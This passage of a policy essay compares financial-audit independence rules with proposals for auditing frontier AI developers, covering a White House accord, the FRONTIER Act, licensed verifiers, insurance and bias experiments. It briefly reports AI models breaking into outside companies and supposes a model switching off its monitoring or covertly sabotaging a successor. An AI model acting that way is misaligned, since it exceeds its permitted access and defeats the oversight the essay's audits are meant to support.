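The international ethics code for accountants, on which many countries base their own rules, sorts the dangers into five kinds. The examples for AI are hypothetical.

| Threat | Auditing a company's accounts | Auditing an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The lead partner owns shares in the client | The evaluator needs the contract renewed |
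| Self-review | The firm audits a bookkeeping system it installed | The firm tests a safety filter it helped to design |
| Advocacy | The firm argues the client's side in a lawsuit | The evaluator lobbies lawmakers for the developer |
| Familiarity | The same partner has handled the client for 15 years | The evaluator used to work on the developer's safety team |
| Intimidation | The client threatens to hire another firm | The developer hints that it will give less access next time |

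Andersen's work for Enron involved at least four of the five threats to auditor independence. The old maxim against judging one's own cause covers only two of the five, conflicts of interest and self-review. An evaluator who owns no shares in an AI developer and built none of its systems could still go easy on former colleagues or worry about losing access.

Under the code, an accountant must identify each threat, judge how serious it is, and then remove its cause, add a safeguard or turn down the work. The accountant must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would accept the result. This test resembles the one in *Caperton* and has the same weakness, since accountants apply it to themselves.

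The code therefore sets numerical limits for some threats. If one public company supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the client's directors and have another accountant review the audit. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. Enron, which supplied 0.6% of its auditor's fees, would have been far below this limit, so a cap based on the whole firm's income can miss a client on whom one office depends.

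The same 15% limit would be too tight for AI. An auditor that worked for all six signatories of the White House accord, charged them equally and had no other clients would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is over the limit. Large accounting firms could easily stay below it, but a small firm that specialises in frontier models probably couldn't.

### The American rules after Enron

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, judges an auditor's independence by four principles. An auditor may not share an interest with the client or have one that conflicts with the client's, audit its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or act as the client's advocate. These principles predate Enron's collapse. Congress decided that they needed specific rules to back them up, and in July 2002 it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act by 99 votes to none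 in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House. Four of its provisions bear directly on who may audit whom:

- **Banned services.** An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial software, value its assets, run its internal audit or manage its staff, among other things. The auditor may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance.
- **Rotation.** The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. The firm can stay. The European Union goes further and makes public companies change firms, usually after ten years.
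- **Cooling-off.** If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm can't audit that client until at least a year has passed.
- **Appointment.** A committee of directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. These directors may not take consulting fees from the company. They can own its shares.

The first provision would have cost Andersen a good part of its $27 million. Under the last one, the finance director can no longer dismiss the firm examining their figures, so the auditor has to please the directors who choose it instead. But the company still pays the auditor, and those directors may also prefer good news.

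These rules are easier to apply quickly than the courts' tests for recusal. They require checking whether the firm designed the filter and when the lead auditor started, rather than judging whether an average person in the auditor's position would be tempted.

### How well audits work now

The Act also ended the profession's main system of self-policing, in which accounting firms reviewed one another. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Every year its inspectors re-examine a selection of audits at the largest firms.

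Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors concentrate on difficult audits, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct, so these figures make auditing look worse than it is. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, and despite detailed standards and real penalties, the best-resourced auditors in the world fell short in a fifth of their inspected audits. Auditors of AI developers are unlikely to do better in their first few years.

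Inspection can have its own conflicts of interest. KPMG, one of those four firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and used confidential lists of audits due for inspection to improve its paperwork for some of them. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams.

The regulator has also lost some of its political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. In July the board's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9% and appointed a new chair and several new members. A similar body for AI would also depend on the government of the day, even if it were independent of the auditors it inspected.

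### Internal audit and the three lines

Unlike outside auditors, who visit, internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls all year. The Institute of Internal Auditors, their professional body, describes where they fit using a "three lines" model. The first line does the work and manages its risks day to day. The second line, made up of specialists in risk and compliance, advises and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which checks whether the other two are doing what they say they do and reports to the board.

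In the Monday company, the head of research and the engineers are the first line, and the safety testers are the second. The third line would be an internal auditor, who never tests the model. The auditor would ask whether the testers had the right version, whether the safety officer read the assessment before signing, and whether the monitoring covers every copy. The auditor could have noticed that the results were three weeks old without knowing how to test a model.

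The company pays its internal auditors, just as Boeing pays its authorized representatives, so it is reasonable to doubt their independence. The profession protects that independence mainly by having internal auditors report directly to the board of directors, which should approve the appointment and removal of the chief internal auditor. The profession's standards also restrict auditors from reviewing activities they were responsible for within the past year.

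The case of WorldCom, a telephone company, shows that internal audit can work. In the spring of 2002, its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team found that the company had recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The chief financial officer, to whom Cooper reported, asked her to delay the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and in June WorldCom admitted to misstating $3.8 billion. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the problem. But Cooper needed courage as well as access to the audit committee, and a company can't count on its internal auditors having that courage.

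For AI developers, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) works through four choices. A company has to decide:

1. what to audit, which could be the model, the larger system around it or the way the company governs itself;
2. whether to use its own staff, an outside firm or a mixture;
3. how often to do it;
4. how much sensitive information the auditors may see.

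The paper finds that audits of the model itself give the most direct insight into dangerous abilities. They are also the hardest for a newcomer to do and overlap most with the safety testers' existing work. An audit of governance may add more to the decision about Monday. Given what happened at Enron, a developer that outsources its internal audit should pick a firm other than its external auditor.

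### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026, archived online by the American Presidency Project, follows this pattern closely. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is the administration's preferred term for AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the new processes to large corporations' financial controls, according to *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (IANS, 2026).

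The fullest account of the terms is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to set up four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from breaking into other systems.
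2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The first two layers correspond roughly to the three lines inside a company, and the others to the outside auditor and the audit committee. The mention of training is useful because it means the controls should apply before any launch. But the auditor checks only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer whose rules let two executives start a model over a weekend could pass the audit by showing that both signed.

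The accord included no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
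| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check, and before the committee has to meet. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, as OpenAI does, its executives will probably choose the auditor, which is what Sarbanes–Oxley was meant to prevent. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim to" hold the committee meeting, which is weaker wording than the rest. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan notes.

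The accord's text allows that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If the administration wants to fill in the details, it has someone who knows how. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the SEC, which writes the independence rules for auditors. (The SEC relaxed some of those rules in his last months there.)

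### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Private auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper has more than 40 contributors from universities, research groups and companies. Some of the contributors' employers already evaluate AI systems or insure against AI failures, and would gain from more auditing.

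The proposal covers the whole organisation, including models used only internally and how the company makes safety decisions. An auditor who looks only at a model can miss risks from the hardware it runs on or from how people decide to use it. The Monday company's weekend procedure would therefore be subject to audit, which goes further than the accord.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, and readers of a report need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four "AI Assurance Levels":

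| Level | What it means | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and speaks mainly to a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, less trust in the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
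| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until the fourth level exists, a company can deceive an auditor if it sets out to. Andersen's complaint about Enron suggests that financial audits have the same weakness. The levels at least discourage a developer from presenting a brief look at one system as approval of the whole company.

Several of the proposed independence rules come straight from accounting. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, as the makers of the imaginary gel could have done with ethics boards. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

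The plan differs from accounting in its timing. A company's accounts for last year don't change, but a developer may update a model the week after an audit. Under the plan, each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they are no longer met. Major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a fresh review, and automated checks would run in between. If starting several hundred copies of a new model counted as a major change, the auditor would hear about it but would still have no vote.

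### Anthropic's reviewers and the accountants' rules

Anthropic has already said it wants the outsiders who review its risk reports to know AI safety research well, have reason to be candid about the company, and be free of major conflicts of interest.

| | Auditor of an American public company | Outside reviewer at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | None | None |
| Other ties | A list of banned services, plus rotation and cooling-off periods | No major conflict of interest |
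| Who chooses | A committee of directors | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| When | Every year | When a report on a model past certain thresholds leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks |
| Who sets the rules | Congress, the SEC and the PCAOB | Anthropic |

Anthropic's rules and the accounting rules are about equally strict on share ownership, although the accounting rules also cover spouses and other close relatives. Anthropic arguably does better on who chooses the reviewer, because its trustees can't own stock in the company, while the directors on an audit committee can. But the trustees can only approve or reject a candidate someone else has chosen, whereas the audit committee chooses the firm itself.

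A general standard is weakest where it covers a reviewer's other ties to the company. Suppose a research group helped Anthropic design a method for detecting sabotage, and later reviewed a report that relied on the method. An accounting firm in that position would have broken a specific rule. For the research group, whether the tie is a "major" conflict is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic would be the first to judge it. The company could easily fix this by writing its own list of disqualifying work.

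Rotation matters less for now because Anthropic's policy is only about three years old, so no one has reviewed its compliance for five years, and there are too few qualified reviewers to discard experienced ones. But familiarity can develop much faster when an assessor works inside the company for weeks, as METR's staff have done at Anthropic. Cooling-off periods are more important because the field is small and people move easily between developers and the groups that evaluate them. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to please the company even if they own no shares in it and receive a fixed fee.

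The last two rows make the largest difference. A finance director can't cancel this year's audit to avoid awkward results. Anthropic decides partly for itself whether it needs a reviewer, and it can revise the rules. It doesn't have this freedom with its accounts, because federal law governs who may audit its revenue now that it has filed to sell shares to the public.

### Auditing before there is a standard

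The main objection is that nobody has agreed what an AI safety auditor should check or who is fit to do it. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, observes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the accord's promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to build its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does omit these definitions.

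An audit without a standard could be worse than no audit if it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed wary. Someone who reads that an independent auditor has checked a developer's controls may not ask which controls the auditor checked.

Accounting's history suggests that audits can be required before there are general standards for conducting them. Congress began to require independent audits of companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but the American profession did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until 1948. A scandal prompted much of the progress in between. In 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork for its drug inventory but had not gone to see the drugs, because auditors usually didn't. Within a year the profession made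 it normal practice to observe a client's inventory and to confirm with its customers what they owed.

That reply is fair but only partly reassuring. Auditors learned from failures that cost investors money, and some failures of advanced AI might be far harder to recover from. The accountants of 1939 also knew how to count drugs once they decided to, whereas no one yet has a reliable way to measure how likely a model is to sabotage its work, however carefully an auditor follows the procedure.

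Auditors can do much of the useful work without such measurement. An auditor with a list of systems and access to the logs could have found the gap in Anthropic's filters or the one in OpenAI's monitoring. Technology auditors already do similar checks. These could begin while researchers argue about how to test for sabotage, as long as the auditors state plainly in their report that it covers the controls and not the model's intentions.

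Standards for the harder part are starting to appear, at least for commercial products. Desai describes a joint service from the professional body for American accountants and an AI insurance company, which combines an established type of report on company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Neither can be ready by 31 December, when the six companies are due to have hired an auditor.

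Until then, the contract has to set the rules that a standard would. It could name the systems the auditor may inspect, include models that the company uses only internally, forbid other paid work, and let the auditor report to the board without going through the chief executive. It could also stop the company from ending the contract early because it dislikes a finding. A developer that wants a demanding audit can have all of these terms by January, but other developers can leave them out. Experiments with auditors in other industries give some reason to expect softer reports when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

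## The case for assessors the developer neither chooses nor pays

Even a demanding contract ends, and an auditor that wants next year's work then needs the client to rehire it. The client never has to explain why it chose someone else. Rules on shareholdings, rotation and banned services leave that choice with the client. Some people therefore think independence rules will keep failing until someone other than the client chooses the assessor, pays it, or both.

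Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. If a public body picks the assessor and the developer pays a fixed fee that it can't withhold, the assessor gains little by pleasing the developer. If the government pays but the developer picks, the assessor still has to be someone the developer likes.

### Private regulators with a state licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the state would set outcomes, such as a limit on the risk of mass casualties, and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations.

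The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary version, in which developers who submit to a licensed body gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. The Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces both ideas and notes that the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's into model legislation.

Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Private bodies could hire specialists and change their tests whenever the models change. They would compete for business, and the state could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes this as a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

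Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their case on the summer's break-ins. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell the public, and no outside institution would have found out if they hadn't.

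Unlike the auditors in the White House accord, a verifier would also judge whether a company's controls are good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, compares verification to a crash test. In the Monday example, the verifier would have to decide whether two signatures and some three-week-old test results are enough.

### A federal bill, a failed bill and a pilot

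The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its verification rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and extend to models they use only internally. The process has five steps.

1. A would-be verifier applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan setting out its own tests and methods. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
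2. The developer retains one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's rules and safeguards are adequate. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version first.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
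5. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend use of the model.

The state defines the required outcome rather loosely. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The bill sets no acceptable probability for such an incident, whereas the FAA sets one for each category of failure. A developer could also argue that faster research counts as a benefit.

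The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a smaller experiment, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. A developer sued for injury or property damage can show the court that a verifier approved its model, but it can't use that approval against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use the approval if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

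This pilot replaces a similar one in Senate Bill 5, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. The governor signed that broader AI law on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026).

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered developers the most. It would have protected them from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general.

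| | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | What approval earns | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from the licensed bodies | The bill names no payer, so presumably the developer | No legal shield. Verification is compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day | In committee |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, by LawAI's account | The developer, by LawAI's account | A shield against lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
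| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, if it wants one | The law names no payer, so presumably the developer | Evidence for private injury and damage suits | Starts October 2027, ends March 2031 |

The federal bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first licence to retain a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and every step took the full time allowed, no developer would need a verifier before the summer of 2028.

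### Developers would still pick their own referee

LawAI objects that all these schemes recreate the conflict of interest they are supposed to correct. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Competition improves a service when the customer wants it to be good, but here the people who need a careful check are outsiders who don't buy the service.

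Bank supervision, which Ball uses as a comparison, illustrates the risk of letting companies choose and pay their assessors. American banks can change supervisors by changing their type of charter, and some supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they oversee. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The office received more than a tenth of its revenue from another bank, Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the office. Supervisors who didn't depend on such fees also missed much of the danger, so the fees can't be the whole explanation.

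The FRONTIER Act partly protects against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A verifier could therefore protect its licence by recommending plenty of corrections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

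But the threat of losing a licence works best against failures that happen often. A verifier could be too lenient for ten years and keep all its fees if no disaster occurred. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. A small firm might refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt it, which is a decent reason for the immunity, but the immunity also leaves a verifier with little of its own money at risk.

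### Insurance and the price of being wrong

LawAI instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer who judges the risk badly loses its own capital. An early precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began inspecting the boilers it insured in 1866 because every explosion it prevented saved it a payment.

Suppose a law made the Monday company carry $1 billion of cover. If the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1%, it must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If it charges $10 million and the real chance is 3%, it will lose an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask which version of the model the testers used. The company can still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that wins the business by carelessly underestimating the risk can expect to lose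 money.

The insurer could offer a lower premium if the company finished the four weeks of testing, and the chief executive could decide whether starting on Monday was worth the higher premium. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) present this flexibility as an advantage of liability in general. The cost rises with the danger, and the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap precautions, choose how to reduce it. But a rich company may simply pay. An insurer could stop the model only by refusing cover, and only if the law forbade running a model without it.

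Insurance also depends on someone being able to sue the developer. SB 813's liability shield would have reduced the losses an insurer might have to cover.

Very large disasters are harder to insure. An insurer that pays at most C faces an expected cost of p × min(L, C), where p is the chance of a disaster and L is the damage. With a 1% yearly chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer with a $1 billion limit expects to pay only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to insist on a precaution that cost $50 million a year, even if the precaution removed the danger entirely.

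American nuclear operators share the losses from large accidents. They buy about $500 million of private insurance for each plant, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every operator must contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. Frontier AI developers could set up a similar pool, but there are only a few of them to fund it, and even $16 billion would be small compared with the damage from the worst disasters they describe.

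Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer. Every developer whose model exceeded a certain amount of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, even if it never released the model. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is roughly the raw amount adjusted for better methods. This is easy to measure, but the fee would be the same for careful and careless companies with equally large runs.

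Insurers also have little information about AI risk. Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn why, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers of businesses using AI can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't price moral hazard, where insured customers take less care, or adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Compulsory cover would reduce adverse selection but not moral hazard. CSIS observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it.

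Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Insurers that do cover these risks may find it cheaper to contest claims than to prevent accidents. In a second essay from LawAI, an employee of an AI insurance company asks whether insurers will spread good practice or just help their customers avoid liability through "legal maneuvering".

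Some harms never produce a claim. If Monday's model tried to switch off its monitoring and failed, nobody would have a loss to sue over, although the attempt would be a serious warning. If it covertly damaged the company's next model, the injury might come years later, after the policy had ended, and the victims might not be able to trace it. In the worst disasters, there might be no working courts to hear a claim. Insurance is better suited to harms that are common, limited and easy to trace, such as a customer's loss of data in a hack.

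Hadfield and Freedman see verification and insurance as complementary, because independent assessments would let insurers price the risk. An insurer could also choose and pay the assessor. The assessor's client would then be a company that loses money, up to the policy limit, when the assessment is wrong.

### Pooled money and assigned assessors

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent board spends on assessors. Since 2002, American public companies have paid for most of the work of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and a company that dislikes an inspection can't reduce its fee. A fund for AI could charge developers according to their spending on computing power. The board would need members from outside the industry, because the six signatories of the White House accord would share an interest in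 cheap, lenient assessments if they controlled the fund.

Pooling the money does little if each developer can still choose the assessor. A public body could assign one, perhaps at random from a list of qualified firms. Random assignment produced more accurate reports in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, after the agencies had given high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The final law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the board.

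Assigning assessors to developers also has drawbacks. A new assessor has to learn how the company works, and a developer may fear an assessor who has just come from a competitor. A law could let developers reject one or two names, as lawyers can with jurors. If there are very few qualified assessors, random assignment might keep sending the same people back to the same developer.

The FRONTIER Act already contains the beginnings of such a system. The Under Secretary may order a licensed verifier to prepare an extra report, for example to check an earlier verifier's findings. If the Under Secretary regularly assigned these reports to verifiers the developer hadn't chosen, the first verifier would know that one of them might repeat its work.

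In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. They will test its models and safeguards and follow its decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because neither exists yet.

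Accenture's other ties to Anthropic may matter more than the fee. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and in December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture makes money when its clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. The SEC's independence rules bar most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client, and would probably disqualify a firm in this position.

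Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would supply only about 0.3% of the firm's revenue, which is roughly $70 billion a year. That is half of Enron's share of Arthur Andersen's revenue. As with Andersen's Houston office, the share that matters is probably the one for the unit doing the work, in this case Accenture's AI business, Faculty. (Accenture itself began as Andersen's consulting arm. The two separated before Enron collapsed.)

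Anthropic deserves some credit for stating the problem. If it had refused to pay until a fund existed, it would have had no embedded evaluators from Accenture. But it could still give up some of its control now, for instance by putting several years' fees into an account run by its Long-Term Benefit Trust and letting the trustees decide whether to renew the contract.

### Government as the assessor

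A government could also do the assessments itself and pay for them from taxes. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before their release, but developers gave it access voluntarily. A compulsory version would resemble the supervision of the largest banks, where government examiners work inside the bank all year and the bank can't remove them.

Governments struggle to hire people whom AI companies would pay much more. The FAA also had too few engineers to oversee Boeing. Licensing private verifiers is partly a way around this shortage, but the officials who license them still have to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult panels of experts.

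Governments also buy and promote AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An official who finds one of their models unsafe may take a tool away from the armed forces or slow the country in a race its leaders want to win. The FRONTIER Act excludes the risks of lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a verifier wouldn't have to consider them.

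The bill also places licensing in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no other federal official could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who wanted the industry to move fast could therefore overrule the government's expert, much as the chief executive can overrule the lead tester.

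In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. Congress could likewise put the licensing of AI verifiers in an agency with no duty to promote the industry. That agency would still answer to politicians who want economic growth and military strength, but its officials would own no shares in the developer.

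## Does a stake in the outcome distort honest expert judgment?

Recusal, committees, independence rules and publicly assigned assessors all require money, time or expertise. They would be much less useful if careful, well-meaning experts could set their interests aside. The Monday company's chief executive and lead tester presumably both want the right answer, and neither would knowingly approve a dangerous model. Researchers have run experiments on whether interests like theirs still affect the conclusions of people who mean well.

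### Two readings of the same accident

In 1993 the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues reported an experiment with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. All the students read the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver who had hit him and the evidence pointed both ways. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one side and offered a dollar for a close guess of the judge's award, which was $30,560. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that students on the motorcyclist's side guessed $14,527 more on average than those on the driver's side. The sum they considered a fair settlement was also $17,709 higher than the sum named by the driver's side.

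*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a later version of the experiment, which tested when the bias arises. Half the students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and half learned it afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. An AI developer's staff are like the students who knew their side from the start, because they know which answer would suit the company before they read the test results.

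The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured the explanation that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because students' one-sided weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

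Practising lawyers show a similar tendency. A survey asked 481 American lawyers with upcoming trials what result they would count as a win. Many were too optimistic, and the more confident they were, the more likely they were to fall short, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says*. In a study of about 2,000 California trials, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants did worse in court than the offer they had turned down. Lawyers' experience made no difference. The California study probably overstates the problem, since people who judge their cases accurately are more likely to settle and stay out of the sample.

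The bias can shrink when people consider the weaknesses in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list those weaknesses. Among the students who did, the gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, compared with $21,783 among the rest, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

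Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise with 468 law students. The exercise made the students' predictions less biased, but not their views of what was fair. It also failed with practising lawyers assessing their real cases, perhaps because they were more invested in the outcomes. The head of research could usefully spend an hour listing reasons not to start the model on Monday, but the lawyers' result is a reason not to rely on the exercise.

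### Auditors who knew what the experiment was about

Professional auditors have training and a code of ethics that students lack. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five accounting problems with no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that they had been hired by the company whose accounting they were judging, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

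The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed. But the cases were hypothetical, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the employer made no difference. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

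Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a company. Afterwards each agent privately estimated the company's true value and earned an extra $3 if the estimate was close to the $14 million valuation given by eight neutral professors. The sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

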